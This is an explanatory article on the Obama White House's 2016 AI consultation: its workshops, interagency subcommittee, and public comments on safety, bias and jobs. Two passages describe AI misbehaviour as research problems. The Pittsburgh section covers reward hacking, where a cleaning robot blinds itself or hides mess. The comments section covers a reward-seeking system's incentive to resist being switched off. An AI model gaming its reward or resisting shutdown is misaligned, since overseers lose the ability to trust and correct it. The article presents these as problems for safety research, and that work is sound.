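# The Obama White House's 2016 public workshops and request for information on the future of artificial intelligence

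## How the White House set up the process in May 2016

The White House Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative was a public consultation that the Obama administration ran in 2016. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, led it. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at OSTP, announced the plan on 3 May and worked on it with the policy adviser Terah Lyons. Public workshops ran from 24 May to 7 July, and anyone could send written comments until 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016) released the 161 comments on 6 September. The administration published its conclusions on 12 October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, "the October report"), together with a plan for federal research. A study of automation and the economy followed in December.

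### The offices involved

Roan's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* traces OSTP to a 1976 act of Congress meant to give the president a permanent source of scientific advice. An executive order created the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) in 1993. Its members are federal departments and agencies, which use it to coordinate their science policy. The director of OSTP, who in 2016 was John Holdren, manages the council, and committees and subcommittees of agency officials do most of its work.

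Two economic offices also took part. The National Economic Council (NEC), which coordinates economic policy inside the White House, co-hosted two of the workshops. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) is older, dating from 1946, and does much of the White House's empirical research on the economy, according to Wikipedia's *National Economic Council (United States)*.

A request for information (RFI) is a formal government notice inviting written comments from anyone. An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a draft and take comments on it first, but an RFI includes no draft rule and does not commit the agency to any action. The Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June, and replying was voluntary.

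### Why artificial intelligence was on the agenda

The October report dated the current wave of progress to about 2010 and attributed it to large collections of data from business, social media, science and government, the better learning methods that this data made possible, and computers powerful enough to run them. It gave the example of the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs identify what is in a photograph. The best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. A more famous result came in March 2016, two months before Felten's announcement, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

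ImageNet is a single contest that counts errors in one way, and the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged how brittle image-labelling programs could be. For many of these models, a person could construct a picture that looked like random noise to a human but that the model would label with high confidence as a specific object.

Most of this progress came from machine learning. In the older approach, the expert system, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code. Machine learning derives rules from examples. The October report describes a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past log-in attempts, marks each one as fraudulent or honest, and divides them into a training set and a test set. It then chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many millions of them. An objective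 function scores each possible setting of the parameters on how well it matches the training set and, usually, on how simple it is. Training is the search for a setting that scores well. The company then uses the test set to check whether the resulting rule also works on log-ins it did not use in training.

Engineers could inspect every number in a trained model, but there were too many to interpret, so usually nobody could give a simple explanation of why the model worked. This was awkward for a government, and it underlies much of what officials wrote in 2016 about prediction and control.

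Companies were investing heavily in AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2016 that machine learning was leading the company to rethink everything it did, and Ginni Rometty of IBM spoke of betting the company on AI. In a same-day report for Fortune, *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, Darrow (2016) also named Microsoft among the firms buying or building the technology. The federal government had supported most American AI research for much of the field's history, and in 2015 it spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research and development in AI-related technologies.

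The administration had also been working on a related subject, big data, for two years. The White House and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, each published a report on it in May 2014. Another White House report, on algorithmic systems and civil rights, came out in May 2016, the same month as Felten's announcement. Officials had therefore already considered whether automated decisions about people are fair, and who is accountable for them, before they turned to AI. The subjects overlap because machine learning needs data, and a system that learns from incomplete or biased data can make existing bias worse.

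Some people also feared superintelligence, a machine intelligence far beyond human ability. In his widely read 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that such a machine might escape human control and that human extinction was a possible result. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book, and in October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. The argument usually relies on a feedback loop in which people have a sufficiently intelligent system design a better one, the better one designs its own successor, and machines soon far surpass human intelligence. The National Science and Technology Council described this "intelligence explosion" and mentioned, without naming them, the industry leaders who had drawn attention to it. It also noted that nobody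 knew whether such an explosion was likely or even possible, and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually after passing the human level.

### Narrow and general AI

Some of the public confusion was about what the words meant. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future* (2016) that he wanted people to have "an accurate mental model" of artificial intelligence. Officials addressed the confusion mainly by splitting the subject in two.

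The White House used "narrow AI" to mean systems for particular applications, such as playing strategic games, translating, driving cars and recognising images. A footnote in the October report adds that narrow AI was a set of separate problems, each with its own mix of methods, rather than a single technique, and that this was why researchers had not been able to turn a solution to one problem into a general one.

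General AI meant a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would exceed that level. The definition of general AI concerns only performance, so a system could meet it without being conscious or working anything like a brain. A machine that beat people at most cognitive tasks but failed at the rest would not qualify.

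Michael Garris, a government scientist who helped lead the interagency group on AI, later compared narrow and general AI in a slide presentation, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. Narrow AI learned from thousands of labelled examples and could not transfer its knowledge to another domain, while general AI would learn from a few examples and transfer what it learned. Garris labelled the narrow column "Today's AI" and the general column "Future AI?".

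### Felten's announcement

In the summary line of his White House blog post of 3 May 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Felten wrote that the purpose was to learn more about the "benefits and risks" of AI. The administration reused the post's title for its October report. Most of the post survives in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), published on 4 May.

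Felten said that AI would help doctors find patterns in medical data and teachers fit their lessons to each student, and that self-driving vehicles might save thousands of lives. He cautioned that the technology was confined to "narrow, specific tasks" and was nothing like the adaptable intelligence of people. He also raised concerns about jobs, since AI would create some and phase out others, and about safety, since AI systems could behave in surprising ways and people increasingly relied on them to advise on decisions and operate machinery.

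He then promised four public workshops, each with academic or non-profit co-hosts. Inside Privacy (2016), a legal blog, listed the programme: law and governance in Seattle on 24 May, AI for social good in Washington on 7 June, safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June, and near-term social and economic effects in New York on 7 July. OSTP later added a fifth event, at Stanford.

The government would also set up an interagency group on machine learning, which would first meet the following week. Felten wrote that the group would work until the end of the administration to increase the use of AI in public services. It might encourage departments to run pilot projects, or the government might fund research on making services more effective. He saw the most promise in areas that are not traditionally technical, including social welfare, criminal justice, health and the running of cities.

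Finally, the workshops would feed into a public report later in the year. Eight weeks later, the Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote in its request for information only that they "may" do so. The weaker wording was perhaps just the caution of a formal notice, and the report did appear.

Felten did not mention superintelligence, human extinction or weapons. Darrow brought up autonomous weapons and displaced workers in the Fortune report that evening. Felten came closest to the worries of Bostrom and Musk with the Pittsburgh workshop and the remark about surprising behaviour. About a month later, in the article *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*, he similarly described keeping AI "safe, controllable, and predictable" as a policy challenge that had already arrived and would in some respects get harder. A reader in May could have taken his silence on the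 larger fears for tact or disbelief. Officials did not give their view of those fears until October.

### The interagency subcommittee

The new group was the NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its charter ran from 6 May 2016, three days after the announcement, to 31 July 2017, about six months beyond the end of Obama's term. Garris listed seven functions:

- advising the NSTC, its Committee on Technology and the Executive Office of the President on federal work in AI;
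- coordinating the use of AI in government operations;
- supporting and advising the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, through which agencies coordinate federally funded computing research;
- helping agencies to work together on policy, research, testing, standards, education, training, privacy and outreach;
- making AI part of federal efforts to diversify the scientific and technical workforce;
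- publishing a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD;
- reporting to federal officials on unclassified uses of AI across the government, and on developments in the private sector.

The National Science and Technology Council described the group's work more briefly in October. The members monitored the state of the art in government, in industry and abroad, watched for important milestones, coordinated the use of AI and the sharing of good practice, and consulted on research priorities. A milestone was a development that marked or foreshadowed a significant leap in capability, such as a robot as good as a person at the whole range of routine housecleaning.

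Felten and Garris were the co-chairs. Felten had joined OSTP as deputy US chief technology officer in May 2015. In *The White House Names Dr. Ed Felten as Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer*, Macgillivray and Smith (2015) introduced him as a Princeton professor of computer science and public affairs who had been the first chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency. Garris was a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. He had worked on neural networks in the late 1980s, shortly before enthusiasm for AI collapsed.

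Lyons was the executive secretary. At OSTP she was policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, and CNAS's *Terah Lyons* lists AI, robotics and intelligent transportation in her portfolio. The Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons* describes her as co-director of the whole initiative. She was also the contact for the request for information, so people who replied by post or fax addressed their comments to her.

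Twenty departments and agencies had seats. Twelve were cabinet departments: Commerce, Defense, Education, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Labor, State, Transportation, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The other eight were the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Science Foundation, NASA, the Agency for International Development, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration. Although intelligence agencies had seats, the charter limited both the research plan and the reporting on government applications to unclassified work.

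Seven White House offices were also members: OSTP, the NEC, the CEA, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of the Vice President. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Environmental Protection Agency were not members, although Felten had named cities and the environment among the areas where AI could improve government. The Federal Trade Commission, where Felten used to work, was not a member either.

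The subcommittee could advise and coordinate, but it could not regulate. None of its seven functions let it make rules, license a product or direct another agency's budget. The Department of Transportation remained responsible for binding rules on self-driving cars and drones. The subcommittee reported to the NSTC's Committee on Technology, under Thomas Kalil of OSTP. The White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology* page lists it as one of eleven groups there, alongside others on nanotechnology and advanced manufacturing. The Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress, has reported that some experts think the NSTC itself has too little authority over the agencies whose science work it is supposed to coordinate.

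It had no power to demand information from companies either. This mattered less in 2016 than it would have later, because most basic AI research came from academics and from commercial laboratories that regularly published their findings, so officials could follow much of the field by reading. The National Science and Technology Council warned that monitoring might become more difficult if competition made the laboratories more secretive.

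## The workshops, May to July 2016

Officials also heard from people in the field in person, at four workshops and an extra one at Stanford. The Stanford workshop took place during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, which the US government was holding on the campus that week. The National Science and Technology Council counted all five workshops, but the AI Now Institute still describes a series of four in its account of the New York event.

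More than 2,000 people attended the five events in person, by the council's count, and more than 3,500 watched the livestream of the Washington event alone. The outside co-hosts also organised separate meetings or conference sessions around each workshop, which government staff attended. In Pittsburgh, some of the most interesting talks were at the separate meeting.

### Seattle, 24 May: law and governance

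OSTP and the National Economic Council held the first workshop with the University of Washington, whose law school and Tech Policy Lab organised it. Boyle, in *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, reported a full auditorium. The main question was whether the government should regulate artificial intelligence. Felten answered that "we are nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI" (MIT Technology Review, *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party*, 2016). Ryan Calo, one of the organisers, thought the government should instead use other tools, such as coordination among agencies and its purchasing power.

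Even without new rules, somebody has to answer for a machine that crashes a car or turns a person down for a loan because of race. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said in the keynote that "My robot did it" was no excuse. He argued that deep learning, the many-layered machine learning behind most of the recent progress, was still 99 percent human work. His argument does not settle whether the programmer, the seller or the owner should pay. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in self-driving vehicles, answered the liability question with "It depends". He wanted each manufacturer to make a public case for the safety of its vehicles, set measures of safety, and monitor them for as long as the vehicles were in use.

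Calo was more concerned with decisions that governments make about people. In Stanford CIS's *White House, University of Washington Co-host Artificial Intelligence Workshop*, he asked listeners to imagine being put on a no-fly list because of a likelihood that a program had calculated from a great deal of information, with no dossier to inspect. "How do you appeal that?" he asked. People normally appeal a decision by challenging the reasons for it, but a trained model may not provide reasons that a person could follow.

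Several academics supported making people who collect large amounts of data and use AI "information fiduciaries", with legal duties of good faith and trustworthiness. These fiduciaries might then be liable for training a system on poor data or for building old prejudices into it. That might give Calo's traveller someone to sue, though it would not explain the decision. The panel also discussed a program that predicted who would commit crimes and appeared to be racially biased. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School blamed the people who use such tools to oppress others, rather than the tools.

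Long-term risk got little time. Etzioni thought people had ample time to deal with general AI later and should work on jobs and privacy now, according to *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), an account for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex.

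### Washington, 7 June: AI for social good

The Washington workshop was about what AI could already do for the public. OSTP's partners were the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, and the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computing researchers set long-range research goals. The consortium counted around 300 attendees. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research gave one keynote, on AI in support of people and society, and Lynn Overmann of OSTP gave the other, on criminal justice. The four themes were urban computing, environmental sustainability, health and public welfare.

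One of the urban projects was Surtrac, a traffic-light control system built by Stephen Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Most American signals follow a fixed plan that engineers tune to average conditions at one moment, and the plan then goes out of date. Surtrac senses approaching traffic and divides up the green time as vehicles arrive. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), gives the results of a first trial in the east of Pittsburgh, where travel times fell by 25 percent, waiting times by over 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent. These figures come from Smith's own group. The network had since grown to 50 intersections, and the city had money to add 150 more. According to Conn, Smith also admitted that an early version had not accounted for pedestrians.

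Milind Tambe, who had earlier used game theory to plan security at airports and ports, described a project called PAWS that plans patrols against elephant poachers. One program learns from records of past poaching where poachers are likely to strike, and a second chooses patrol routes that should deter them at the lowest cost. PAWS bases its model of poachers on their recorded behaviour instead of assuming, as standard game theory does, that they are perfectly rational.

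The wardens' records are not a fair sample of what happens in a park, because wardens must keep their routes unpredictable. Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Conn that birdwatchers go only where they expect birds and police patrol only where they expect criminals. He said researchers could model such a bias and correct for it if the data varied enough, but "when the bias is extreme, nothing can be done". Overmann and a White House colleague, Roy Austin, both described trouble with inadvertently biased programs in their work on crime and police brutality.

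### Stanford, 23 June: the added session

More than 300 people came to the Stanford event, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence’s social benefits* (2016). Fifteen speakers from government and academia talked for four hours, mostly about who would get to shape the technology. Stanford professors Russ Altman, who works on bioengineering and medicine, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, chaired the event. Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, asked how to include everyone in the conversation and previewed the request for information. Li argued that the direction of AI depended on who went into computer science, and that the field needed more women.

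The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term Stanford project to publish reports on the field, co-hosted the workshop at the university. Barbara Grosz of Harvard said its first report would cover everyday uses of AI in cities, such as transport, public safety and services in low-income communities.

### Pittsburgh, 27 June: the technical day

Carnegie Mellon held a public workshop with OSTP on 28 June. The day before, the university separately hosted a technical meeting to prepare for it (Carnegie Mellon University, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Both events were about how engineers could make AI systems safe and show that they were. Some experts considered this more important to the future of AI than better algorithms. The university gave the example of an autonomous car driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night.

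An attendee who worried about superintelligence published detailed notes on both days. According to these notes, Horvitz gave the first talk of the technical meeting, on failures that designers do not foresee. A team that checks a system against a single model of the world will miss any error that the model cannot represent. To catch some of these "unknown unknowns", Horvitz suggested running several models and investigating any problem that appeared in at least one of them. He then called superintelligence the elephant in the room, which amused the audience. He said scientists would have to engage with the public's fears and with the experts who shared them, but did not say whether he thought the fears were reasonable.

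Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon, who claimed to speak for a consensus of the university's computer scientists, talked about testing AI systems, which can behave in far too many ways for engineers to try them all. Engineers can instead test a random sample of situations or try to prove mathematically that the system is safe. Moore pointed out that attempts at a proof often turn up dangerous cases nobody had considered. Sarah Loos of Google noted the next day that such proofs can take a huge amount of computing.

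Moore also feared the public's reaction to an accident. AI could soon save many lives, but people would notice one death and not the hundreds of people it saved. He thought a single accident could freeze research for 12 to 24 months. This argument gave every researcher a reason to work on safety, including those who thought superintelligence was nonsense. It also implied that public fear was itself a danger, so anyone who talked about human extinction could look like part of the problem. The attendee wrote that the strategy made sense only if long-term worries were completely unfounded.

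Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute disagreed with the general mood. He said it is difficult to specify what people value. The parameters in a trained model do not correspond neatly to the things people care about, so values that were slightly wrong along one parameter could lead to a very bad outcome. He also raised the problem of instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help it reach its main goal, and argued that they become important once systems are too complex for people to understand. The audience listened politely, and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed.

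Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, mostly summarised a paper that had come out that month. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They describe five problems, and they use the same imaginary robot, which cleans offices, to illustrate all of them:

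- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the owners about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping, but it must not learn about electrical outlets by putting a wet mop in one.
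- Distributional shift: the robot has learned to clean offices, and its habits may be dangerous on a factory floor.

In the vase and hidden mess examples, the designer has chosen the wrong objective function. In the phone example, the designer knows what the robot should do but cannot practically check often enough. In the wet mop and factory floor examples, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong.

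A designer can subtract points if the robot breaks the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. The designer could instead penalise any change to the surroundings, measured as the distance between their present state and their state at the start. The robot would then try to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Smith's traffic lights were a real case of much the same mistake, since a designer who thinks only about vehicles can make things worse for pedestrians.

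Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed without superintelligence, and that including it often made the discussion too speculative. In Pittsburgh, Amodei called the long-term worries extreme versions of accident risk. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and that current systems were the best place to start. This middle position kept the long-term problem on the agenda without requiring sceptics to believe in it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls Amodei and colleagues' paper a commonly cited taxonomy, and compares three of its problems with real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

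### Pittsburgh, 28 June: the public day

Seventeen experts spoke at the public workshop. William Scherlis, who organised it, said there was "a window of opportunity" to build safety into the way engineers design AI, because the practice was still forming (Spice, 2016, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*).

Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, said AI systems needed verification, validation, security and control. Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its requirements, and validate it by checking that those requirements are correct and complete. Mike Wagner of Carnegie Mellon gave the example of a rule that a car shall stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. A car could obey that rule and still hit someone who crosses elsewhere.

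Matheny also wanted people to be able to audit AI systems, which he considered a weaker demand than a full explanation of each decision. Intelligence agencies most needed help with rare events that have very high stakes, but machine learning is weakest there because there is little data about such events.

Dietterich took up the theme of Horvitz's talk. A system may be robust against errors its designers modeled, such as a sensor that is sometimes wrong, and still fail when it meets something outside the model. Dietterich suggested making the model broader, running several models in parallel, and having people search creatively for flaws. Such a search can find problems but cannot prove that a system is safe. He also wanted systems to identify a thing in more than one way, such as by its owner and its purpose, so that a mistake in one description would matter less.

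Several speakers returned to public opinion. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared AI with genetically modified crops, which had failed to spread in Europe after a public backlash despite what he saw as large benefits. When one panel discussed the government's role, no panellist was willing to say that it should regulate the design of AI systems. They preferred that it guide developers and set certification standards, which was close to what Felten and Calo had said in Seattle.

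The attendee was surprised that almost everyone refused to take long-term risk seriously, and thought that none of them knew the research on it. However, the attendee estimated that 70 to 100 people were watching at any given time but spoke to only about a dozen from outside organisations working on extreme risks, and later admitted not asking any of them directly whether they knew the research. The notes also came with a warning that they covered only points relevant to controlling a very capable machine, which made the subject seem to come up more often than it did.

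The official programme fits this account fairly well. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists four panels for the public day, on applications, algorithms, mathematical models and safety engineering, and none on the long term. It also shows that the attendee's notes wrongly treat the two days as a single conference co-hosted by the White House. Horvitz, Mallah and Amodei, who discussed superintelligence or the loss of control most directly, all spoke on the university's own day. Felten was there and heard the topic raised, but someone who came only for the White House event would have heard much less about it.

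### New York, 7 July: AI Now

The New York workshop covered the social and economic effects of AI over the next five to ten years. OSTP and the National Economic Council held it with New York University's Information Law Institute. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who had also spoken in Seattle, and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired it under the name AI Now. About 100 experts met in a closed workshop during the day, then joined a free public event in the evening. The four themes were inequality, labour, health care and ethics. In NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), Crawford asked who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they worked and who would face the risks.

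Some speakers wanted much more public control than those in Seattle had asked for. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard had studied a Google advertising program that offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black, such as her own first name. According to GeekWire, she told the audience that she had asked Google to change the program and that the company "chose not to do so". She wanted elected officials to control the norms such programs follow, and the programs to be open to testing or inspection. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said an independent panel reviewed the company's health work in Britain, where privacy rules were stricter. Sweeney replied that in the United States "you just get the data".

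Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, gave the administration's view of jobs. He did not expect mass unemployment. He pointed out that few of the jobs of the 1700s still exist, yet over time about 95 percent of people who want work have found it. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence* (2016) summarises the reasoning: new technology has usually changed which workers employers want without reducing overall demand for workers.

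Furman was more worried about pay. The traditional argument leaves open the possibility, he said in the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016), that people keep their jobs only because "we are willing to do them for lower wages". A shop that can install a kiosk has less reason to pay a cashier well. He said earlier waves of automation had increased inequality and AI could do so again. It could also push some people out of the workforce while they looked for new jobs. He wanted more education, training and help with finding work. He opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult, because he thought it meant giving up on people's ability to adapt.

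Furman also worried that there would be too little AI. In December, when the White House published its study of automation, he told reporters that "our biggest economic concern is that we won't have enough of it", according to GeekWire. Nextgov's *How to Protect Workers From Job-Stealing Robots* (2016) had made the case in September. If robots were replacing most workers, the economy would be producing more with fewer people. Instead, American businesses had added 15 million jobs since early 2010, while output per hour had grown slowly, which holds back wages. That was good evidence that robots were not taking most jobs in 2016, but it could not show what later systems would do. Faster growth in output per hour also would not address Furman's own concern about the cashier, whose wages may fall while the average rises.

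The organisers published their own recommendations in September as the AI Now report. Boing Boing (2016) reproduced one of them, which was to make the people who develop AI more diverse in gender, background and discipline, because a narrow group is less likely to consider the needs of people outside it. The report also recommended giving affected communities a part in oversight and giving outside researchers legal room to audit AI systems. The symposium grew into the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, which officially launched in November 2017.

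## The request for information and its 161 responses

At the workshops, officials heard mainly from experts, but anyone could answer the request for information online, by fax or by mail. OSTP published the request on 27 June 2016, the day before the public workshop in Pittsburgh, and accepted replies until 22 July. OSTP wanted "a view of AI across all sectors" so that it could recommend directions for research and identify challenges and opportunities.

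The Office of Science and Technology Policy listed eleven topics. The first four were the themes of the workshops announced in May, with safety and control third. The next two were the most fundamental questions in AI research and its most important gaps. The next three covered training people and the difficulty universities had in keeping their AI staff, research across disciplines, and data sets for training AI systems. The tenth was "market shaping", which means encouraging companies to develop a new product by offering prizes or promising to buy it once it exists. The eleventh was for any other information respondents wanted to add.

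People could choose which topics to address, but OSTP would not consider a response of more than 2,000 words. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, printed its word count, 1,862, at the top of its response. The first topic, "the legal and governance implications of AI", was the closest OSTP came to directly asking whether the government should regulate AI.

Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University, complained in *On Artificial Intelligence and the Public Good* that leaving research ethics off the list was "a significant blind spot". Vallor also thought that fears of superintelligence too often hid more immediate problems, such as automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine far more than its abilities justify because it behaves a little like a person.

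### Who replied

When Felten and Lyons released the responses on 6 September, they described the respondents as individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organisations and industry. The full file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains formal position papers from companies, trade associations, scientific societies and civil rights groups, along with single-line comments from some private citizens. One wrote "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and another suggested putting the questions to the AI. A respondent from a seminary in Budapest proposed using opera and Bible melodies to give robots "Ancestral Voices". OSTP had warned that it might post comments unchanged, and it seems to have removed little except contact details.

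There were fewer than 161 respondents. Responses 5, 6 and 7 are one person's comments in three parts, and 12 and 13 are identical copies of a student's. Responses 104 and 106 are two nearly identical versions from X, the Alphabet company formerly called Google X. These repeats alone bring the number of separate respondents down to 157 at most. (When the government asked for comments on an AI plan in 2025, NITRD removed the duplicates and still posted 10,068 responses.)

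Some respondents had also taken part in the workshops. The Computing Community Consortium, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, submitted a response that covered the workshop's outcome, according to Wright's *The Future of AI* (2016). Its co-host, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also responded, as did Frank Pasquale, a University of Maryland law professor who had spoken at AI Now in New York.

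### Long-term risk

Nick Bostrom, replying for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed four "shovel ready" research topics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make very capable machines safe, included them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, its selection of the responses.

- Scalable oversight: researchers would look for ways to keep a learning system behaving as if someone were watching closely, even when feedback becomes rare or stops.
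- Interruptibility: a system designed to collect as much reward as possible may collect none while it is switched off, which gives it an incentive to resist being stopped. Researchers would try to remove that incentive, so that people could always halt the system in an emergency.
- Reward hacking: researchers would try to stop systems from taking unintended shortcuts to their goals, such as causing problems in order to earn a reward for solving them.
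- Value learning: designers would have the system infer what its users want, without direct feedback. This is hard because people are not perfectly rational, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to their preferences.

Bostrom's institute thought progress on value learning would ease some of the other problems, because designers would no longer have to specify the objective exactly. Scalable oversight and reward hacking were also among the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' paper on accidents, which Google, X and the Future of Life Institute cited.

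MIRI sent two responses. Nate Soares wrote that a machine might pursue its programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what its designers had intended, and that this worry had little to do with the conscious, rebellious machines of Hollywood films. Andrew Critch thought that machine learning researchers were badly prepared for this because their field had recently advanced by building things and seeing what happened. He wanted AI researchers to learn to try to break their own systems, as computer security experts do, before anyone built a machine too capable for trial and error.

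The Future of Life Institute explained why designers might get the goals wrong. People rely on so much shared, unspoken knowledge when they talk about their values that any formal description will probably leave out important parts. Even with a lot of effort, they cannot reliably identify what is missing.

The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed fears of "rogue AI" because, it said, they assumed machines could become sentient. Soares had also rejected that assumption, so the objection does not affect the argument about goals. It does apply to the comment from a private citizen who mentioned the Terminator films and wrote that once robots became self-aware "its over for us".

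The Niskanen Center objected more persuasively that nobody had quantified the risk or shown that a runaway AI was possible, and that officials who speculated about doomsday might encourage reckless regulation. But ignorance about a risk is also a reason to study it, and the center itself approvingly quoted a call from the Future of Life Institute to support AI safety research.

The AAAI wanted the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", which would draw on how other engineers handle safety. It pointed out that AI systems can make decisions faster and on a larger scale than people can monitor, as had already happened in high-speed financial trading, and said the government should consider whether to limit speed and scale in some settings. The association also said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that false perceptions of a threat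 should not hold back research.

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price claimed nearly the opposite, citing a survey in which most AI researchers thought general AI was more likely than not to arrive well within this century. Both claims could be true, since a person can expect general AI and still doubt that machines will go far beyond it. The AAAI, however, gave no figures for its claim. Price wanted a standing government body with an explicitly long-term remit, because otherwise short-term problems might always take priority over long-term ones.

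Concern about general AI came from industry as well as from philosophers and specialist institutes. According to MIRI, Manuel Beltran of the aircraft maker Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Beltran also worried that software copies of human brains might allow the richest and most powerful people to multiply their influence.

Several respondents asked for funding for safety research. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory, wanted public funding to begin before serious problems occurred. The Future of Life Institute said companies might not pay for enough of this work, because valuable AI products finance more AI research but not necessarily research on safety, ethics and policy. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, estimated that about 10,000 scientists were working on making machines intelligent,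 but only about 100 people were working full time on controlling them.

### Jobs

Respondent 15 signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" and warned that research on AI would automate one of the most common jobs in the country. Chris Nicholson of the AI company Skymind counted 3.5 million truckers and more than 5 million people in related work, and expected the government to do too little for them. He suggested looking at a basic income or at Danish "flexicurity", under which employers can easily dismiss workers, who then receive support and retraining.

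The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considered the fear of mass unemployment wrong. It argued that when a company replaces a worker with a cheaper machine, it passes the savings on in lower prices or higher wages, and people spend that money on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. Even if this is right, the worker who was replaced may not get one of the new jobs. The center accepted that some workers would lose, and thought the government should help them move quickly to new work.

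X was less sure that anyone knew how to do that. It noted that two-thirds of the 2030 workforce had already finished their traditional education, and that programmes to retrain adults were hard to run and did not always succeed. This was a problem for the case Furman had made in New York, which relied heavily on education and training.

The Center for Data Innovation and Pasquale also disagreed about what kind of AI the government should encourage. The National Science Foundation's robotics programme supported only robots that work with people. The center objected because it expected robots that replace workers to bring greater economic benefits in the long run. Pasquale wanted law and policy to favour machines that assist workers, at least in parts of health care where the results are better. A robot might be able to replace a home carer whose job is only cooking, bathing and emptying bedpans.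 But isolation is bad for people's health, and a carer trained to relieve it would be much harder to replace. Pasquale's example suggests that the number of jobs at risk depends partly on how employers and governments define those jobs, which a forecast based on present duties will miss.

### Bias and the existing law

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, shared the worry that workshop speakers had raised about biased data in AI systems. It wanted more research on the problem and said that independent review of such systems might be necessary. It also credited AI with leading some companies to hire more people without college degrees, whom human recruiters often overlook.

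The Software & Information Industry Association replied that laws against discrimination already applied to AI. In employment, for example, a practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is illegal unless it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, it is illegal if another practice would meet the employer's needs without the same effect.

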